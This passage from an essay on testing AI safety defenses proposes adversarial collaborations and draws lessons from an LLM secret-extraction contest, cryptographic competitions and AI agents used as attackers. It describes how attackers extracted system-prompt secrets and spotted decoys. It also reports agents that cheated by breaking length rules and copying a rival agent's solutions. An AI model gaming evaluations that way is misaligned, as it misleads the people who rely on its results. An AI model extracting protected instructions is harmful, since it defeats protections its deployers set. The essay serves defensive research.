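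The consortium described serious challenges to both theories and declined to name a winner. IIT's supporters replied that two of their three predictions had held up, and that the third may have failed because only 12 electrodes covered the relevant area, compared with 472 at the front of the brain. GNWT's supporters argue in *GNW theoretical framework and the 'Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace'* that the results confirm several of their predictions, and that the study couldn't test the most central ones because it used only clearly visible pictures.

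The GNWT side has a reasonable scientific point, but the leaders of both theories had approved the methods before anyone collected data. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* (October 2026) blames the measurements more than the theories. Supporters of both theories have since joined a follow-up in monkeys and mice, which Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026) describe in *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*.

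Agreeing on a test therefore doesn't guarantee agreement about what it shows. Ferrante and colleagues point out that a theorist can give up a prediction about a brain area and keep the mathematical core of the theory. Someone who publishes a defense has less room to do this. If they claim that attackers succeed in at most 10 of 200 scenarios, and attackers then succeed in 30, they have no deeper theory to fall back on.

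### A joint test of a defense

Mellers and colleagues end with practical advice, most of which would work for the hypothetical email filter. The filter's claim, threat model and budget would stay as they are in the draft registration, but the attackers would also have to agree to them.

| Advice from 2001 | Use for the email filter |
|---|---|
| Ask a trusted colleague to settle disputes and control the data | The arbiter keeps a fixed copy of the filter and the assistant, and runs the scoring program |
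| Record which results would change each side's mind | Both sides sign a statement that 11 successes refute the claim, and that the attackers will report a failed attempt as openly as a successful one |
| Let each side propose one more experiment | The authors may repair the filter once, and the attackers then get a second full budget |
| Write one paper, with separate discussions if needed | The paper gives the results for both versions of the filter |
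| Let the arbiter publish with one side if the other won't cooperate | Neither side can suppress a result it dislikes |
| Set deadlines | The authors hand over working code within two weeks |

These rules would have prevented most of the Sabre dispute, because an arbiter with a frozen copy of the code could have confirmed the first break in an afternoon.

Both sides could also write down how likely they think a break is. If the authors say 5% and the attackers say 80%, the result shows who judged the defense better. Over many such tests, readers would learn whose estimates to trust.

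The comparison with psychology is imperfect because attackers have less at stake. Hertwig and Kahneman each had a theory to defend, so each had a reason to design a good experiment. An attacker who fails loses little, and may prefer to fail if they hope to work with the defense's developers again. Even when both sides agree on a test, someone still needs to check that the attackers are competent and trying.

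In most outside tests of AI defenses, one side sets the terms. In a bounty program such as Anthropic's, the company chooses the forbidden questions, the grading and the reward. A company that hires a red team usually decides which system the team may attack and for how long. Researchers who retest published defenses choose their own targets and attacks, and contact the authors only afterwards, if at all. These tests can be rigorous, but the other side hasn't agreed in advance to accept the result.

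### A contest with separate defenders and attackers

A contest can give defenders and attackers the same rules, though the organizers write them. Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues (2024) describe one held at a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning in *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition*. Teams first built defenses to stop a language model, either GPT-3.5 or Llama-2-70B, from revealing a secret six-character code that was included in its instructions. Other teams then tried to extract the codes.

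A defense could include extra instructions for the model and filters on its answers. The organizers checked that each one still allowed useful answers to ordinary questions, and accepted 44 of the 72 submitted. Attackers could practice as much as they liked on copies with random codes. In the scored round they had ten guesses per defense, and each new chat cost them points. A team's score for extracting a code was

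(1,050 − 50 × number of chats + bonus for speed) × 0.85ⁿ

where *n* is the number of teams that extracted that code. The last factor is 0.85 if only one team succeeded and about 0.20 if ten did. This rewarded attackers for working on the defenses that had held up best, whereas academics who retest defenses may prefer easy targets.

Attackers got past all 44 defenses at least once. They succeeded in 4% of the 137,063 chats, but teams got past the defense they were attacking at least once in 610 of 1,186 cases, or 51%. The second figure is more relevant to security, because an attacker can keep trying.

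The attackers could chat with the defended models but couldn't see how the defenses worked, though the most successful teams figured it out. All three winning defenses planted false codes as decoys, and attackers learned to recognize them. Some defenses helped the attackers because the model's answer changed when it contained the real code, so a team could test a possible code without using one of its ten guesses. Longer conversations also seemed to help. About 15% of successful chats had four or more messages from the attacker, compared with 6% of unsuccessful ones.

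Experience with defenses seems to have helped teams attack them. Many teams correctly assumed that others had built defenses like their own. Two of the three winning attack teams had also built one of the three best defenses.

The contest doesn't show how often published defenses fail, since the teams built theirs for the contest. Defenders also had an unusually easy job because they knew exactly which six characters to protect, while a developer who wants to block "harmful" answers has no exact list of what to block. Debenedetti and colleagues had to change the rules during the contest, which could have affected the rankings but hardly explains why every defense failed.

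### What cryptographers do differently

Cryptographers have used public competitions for decades. In 2017, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) posted 69 complete submissions to a competition for encryption and signature methods that would resist quantum computers. Anyone could study the designs and publish an attack.

*Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes* (Bernstein, 2023) traced what happened to all 69. Bernstein counted a design as broken if a published attack on its smallest recommended version takes less work than finding a key for AES-128, a standard cipher, by trying every possibility. NIST estimates that this search takes about 2¹⁴³ basic operations. If it was unclear how much work an attack would take, he counted the design as unbroken. The table gives totals from his lists as of December 2023.

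| Group | Designs | Broken by December 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| All first-round submissions | 69 | 33 (48%) |
| Unbroken at the end of the first round | 48 | 12 (25%) |
| Unbroken and chosen by NIST for the second round | 28 | 10 (36%) |
| Unbroken but not chosen | 20 | 2 (10%) |

Bernstein lists 21 designs that attackers broke in the first round, which ended in January 2019, though he says 20 elsewhere in the paper. Attackers broke 12 more after that round. One of them was Rainbow, which can be broken in an average of 53 hours on a laptop. Another, SIKE, reached the fourth round a few weeks before researchers broke it in about ten minutes on a single processor core. If NIST had ended its review after the first round, it would have missed more than a third of the failures now known.

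The designs NIST chose also failed more often than the unbroken ones it passed over. NIST may have chosen badly, but attackers probably also spent more time on designs still in the competition. The numbers are small, and one paper accounts for four of the ten breaks among the chosen designs. Still, the fact that only two of the other 20 failed is weak evidence that the remaining 18 are secure. Likewise, the lack of a known break is weak evidence that an AI defense is secure if nobody has seriously attacked it.

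AI safety could copy cryptography's incentives for attackers. Cryptographers get credit for breaking a single well-known submission, but researchers rarely get credit for breaking a single image defense. A public list of candidate defenses, with a fixed date for choosing among them, might give attackers a similar reason to work on individual defenses.

Other parts of the process would be harder to copy. NIST could set the same security target for every submission, while AI researchers don't agree on what counts as a successful jailbreak. Cryptographers could spend years on designs that stayed mostly the same, but a company may replace its language model within months. A filter that protected the old model may not protect the new one.

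A competition also works best if at least one entry is good enough to win. Dozens of the cryptographic submissions have no known break, but the SaTML contest had no such group to choose from. Partial protection also has more value in AI than in cryptography. An encryption method that a laptop can break in a weekend is useless, but a filter that stops nine out of ten casual attackers may still be worth running.

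### AI agents as attackers

Expert attackers are scarce, so several research teams have tested whether AI agents can do some of their work. The final version of AutoAdvExBench, published by Carlini and colleagues in July 2025, reports that their best group of agents broke 37% of the real image defenses. The best single agent in the March version broke 21%. The group also broke 87% of a second set, which reimplements known defenses in clean, simple code for a self-study course.

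Success on these exercises was a poor guide to success on real code. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the exercises but only 13% of the real defenses, and Claude Opus 4 broke 79% of the exercises but only 30% of the real defenses. Researchers who test an agent only on tidy examples could therefore greatly overestimate its ability to break real defenses. In the March version, Carlini and colleagues also gave agents the published papers that explained how to break some of the defenses, but this didn't noticeably help. They caution that success on the benchmark doesn't prove that a defense is broken, because the benchmark's copy of the defense may differ from the original or use poor settings.

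If an agent breaks 37% of weak defenses, its failure to break a particular defense is only slight evidence that the defense is sound. By Bayes' rule, a reader who was 50% confident that the defense was sound would become about 61% confident.

Prompt-injection defenses may be easier targets for agents, because an attack can be ordinary text. *Locks Tested Without Burglars*, a 2025 workshop paper, used coding assistants such as Claude Code to read the code of three defenses and write attacks against them. This raised attack success rates by up to 50–60%. Two of the three, Data Sentinel and MELON, also failed when Nasr and colleagues tested them, so the paper mainly adds a third defense, DRIFT, and a cheaper kind of tester. The paper calls the assistants "practical adversarial collaborators", but they don't help set the terms of the test or have a position to defend.

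*Claudini* (2026) used agents to improve attack programs. An agent received more than 30 published attack methods and their results, wrote a new method, tested it with a fixed amount of computing, and used the result to plan the next one. The new methods need access to a model's weights.

On an open OpenAI model that screens messages for harmful content, the best new method succeeded on 80% of 40 test requests, compared with 48% for the best existing method. A second, independent run reached 75%. On the larger version of MetaSecAlign, new methods made the model output a chosen word in all 50 test cases, compared with 82% for the best earlier automated method. The agents had developed these methods on unrelated models, so they hadn't just exploited a quirk of MetaSecAlign.

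The 80% figure is probably slightly too high. For each run of 100 versions, *Claudini* reports the one that scored best on the test requests, and the best of many scores is usually partly due to luck. The existing methods had the same advantage, but there were only 33 of them. Making a model output one harmless word is also easier than making an agent send someone's files to a stranger.

The agents mostly recombined and tuned ideas from earlier methods, and did much worse without the collection. Some also cheated. When one agent ran out of real improvements, it exceeded the allowed length for attack strings and tried many random starting points until one scored well, which raised its score on the practice request but not on the test requests. Another looked at the solutions of a competing agent on the same computers. Anyone who uses such agents as testers needs to hide some test cases from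 them and check how they got their results.

*Claudini* proposes that surviving this kind of automated research should be the minimum requirement for a new defense. This is sensible as long as it remains a minimum. If an agent breaks the defense, the authors learn this before publication, using little expert time. If the agent fails, a person or a different kind of attack may still break the defense. *Claudini*'s agents worked only on attacks that search for strings of tokens, while many of the jailbreaks that people use are written in ordinary language. Developers have also released stronger models since these studies, so the results are a lower limit on what agents can do.

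### Outside attackers and the six causes

Outside attackers are most useful for addressing the two most common causes of failure, static attacks and weak adaptive attacks in the original tests. They can study the defense and have no reason to stop when the first attempt fails. Nearly all the retests described earlier support this, but the evidence is partly circular, because researchers know about these failures because outsiders found them and can't count the ones outsiders missed.

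Outsiders are also good at discovering the secrets that defenses rely on. Carlini recovered AI-Guardian's secret by querying it, and the SaTML attackers identified decoys and filters through a chat window. Defense authors can't easily judge how hard a secret is to guess because they already know it.

Attackers may not notice that a dataset is too small. If a defense works only on MNIST, an attacker may fail to break it there and never learn that it fails on larger images. Designing the test jointly helps, because the attackers can refuse to take part unless it includes a harder dataset.

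In an adversarial collaboration, the defense's authors will check the grading for harmless answers counted as successful attacks, and the attackers will check it for real successes that were missed. When only one side checks, the remaining errors tend to favor that side, so an adversarial collaboration should catch more grading errors than a bounty program in which the company has the final say.

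Mistakes in code are easiest to catch when attackers write their own attack and can read the defense. An independent attack wouldn't have shared the bug in Sabre's original test. But outsiders who rely on a common benchmark can inherit its mistakes, as researchers did with BackdoorBench's faulty training schedule.

### Cost and skill

An adversarial collaboration on a defense could be faster than the one on consciousness, whose results came out more than two years after its published plan. Forty hours of expert work, an arbiter and a few weeks would be enough to test many image defenses. Defenses for language models might also need human testers and more computing. This is too much to require for every early idea, but reasonable for a defense that a company plans to rely on.

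Contests can attract a lot of work for little money. The SaTML organizers gave each of 163 registered teams $20 in credits, at most $3,260 in total, and also offered prizes and travel grants. The contestants volunteered their time, but few defenses are interesting enough to attract that many people.

Attackers vary widely in skill. Of the 65 teams that attacked defenses in the contest, 30 never extracted a code. An author who had hired one of those 30 could have reported that independent attackers found nothing. Using several teams reduces this risk. If each had the average 51% chance of breaking a given defense and their results were independent, five teams would all fail only about 3% of the time. The chance is higher if the defense is strong, or if the teams think alike and so miss the same things. Authors should therefore choose attackers who have broken similar defenses before, and report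 how they chose them.

### Conflicts of interest and published attacks

Money and credit can distort the result in either direction. Attackers who earn a bonus for each break may exploit loopholes in the rules, as some participants in Anthropic's bounty program did with the grading. Attackers paid by the authors may hesitate to embarrass them. A fixed fee removes the first problem and reduces the second. An arbiter with the right to publish prevents either side from hiding the outcome. If attackers become coauthors, the paper should describe what they did and disclose whether they helped design the defense.

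People can also misuse the attacks that outsiders publish. *Claudini* released its attack programs, arguing that they work only with access to a model's weights, aren't a dramatic improvement on earlier attacks, and help defenders find weaknesses that exist anyway. Debenedetti and colleagues released all their contest chats because extracting a six-character code has little use outside the contest. Both arguments are reasonable in these cases, but they don't justify publishing a jailbreak that gets a public product to help with biological weapons, because anyone could copy it within minutes.

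The two sides should therefore agree before the test on what to publish and when. For a dangerous attack on a product in use, they could report the threat model, the budget and the success rate immediately, then give the company a set period to fix the weakness before releasing more. Some prompts may need to stay private permanently. The arbiter can run those prompts and confirm the success rate, so readers don't have to trust either side.
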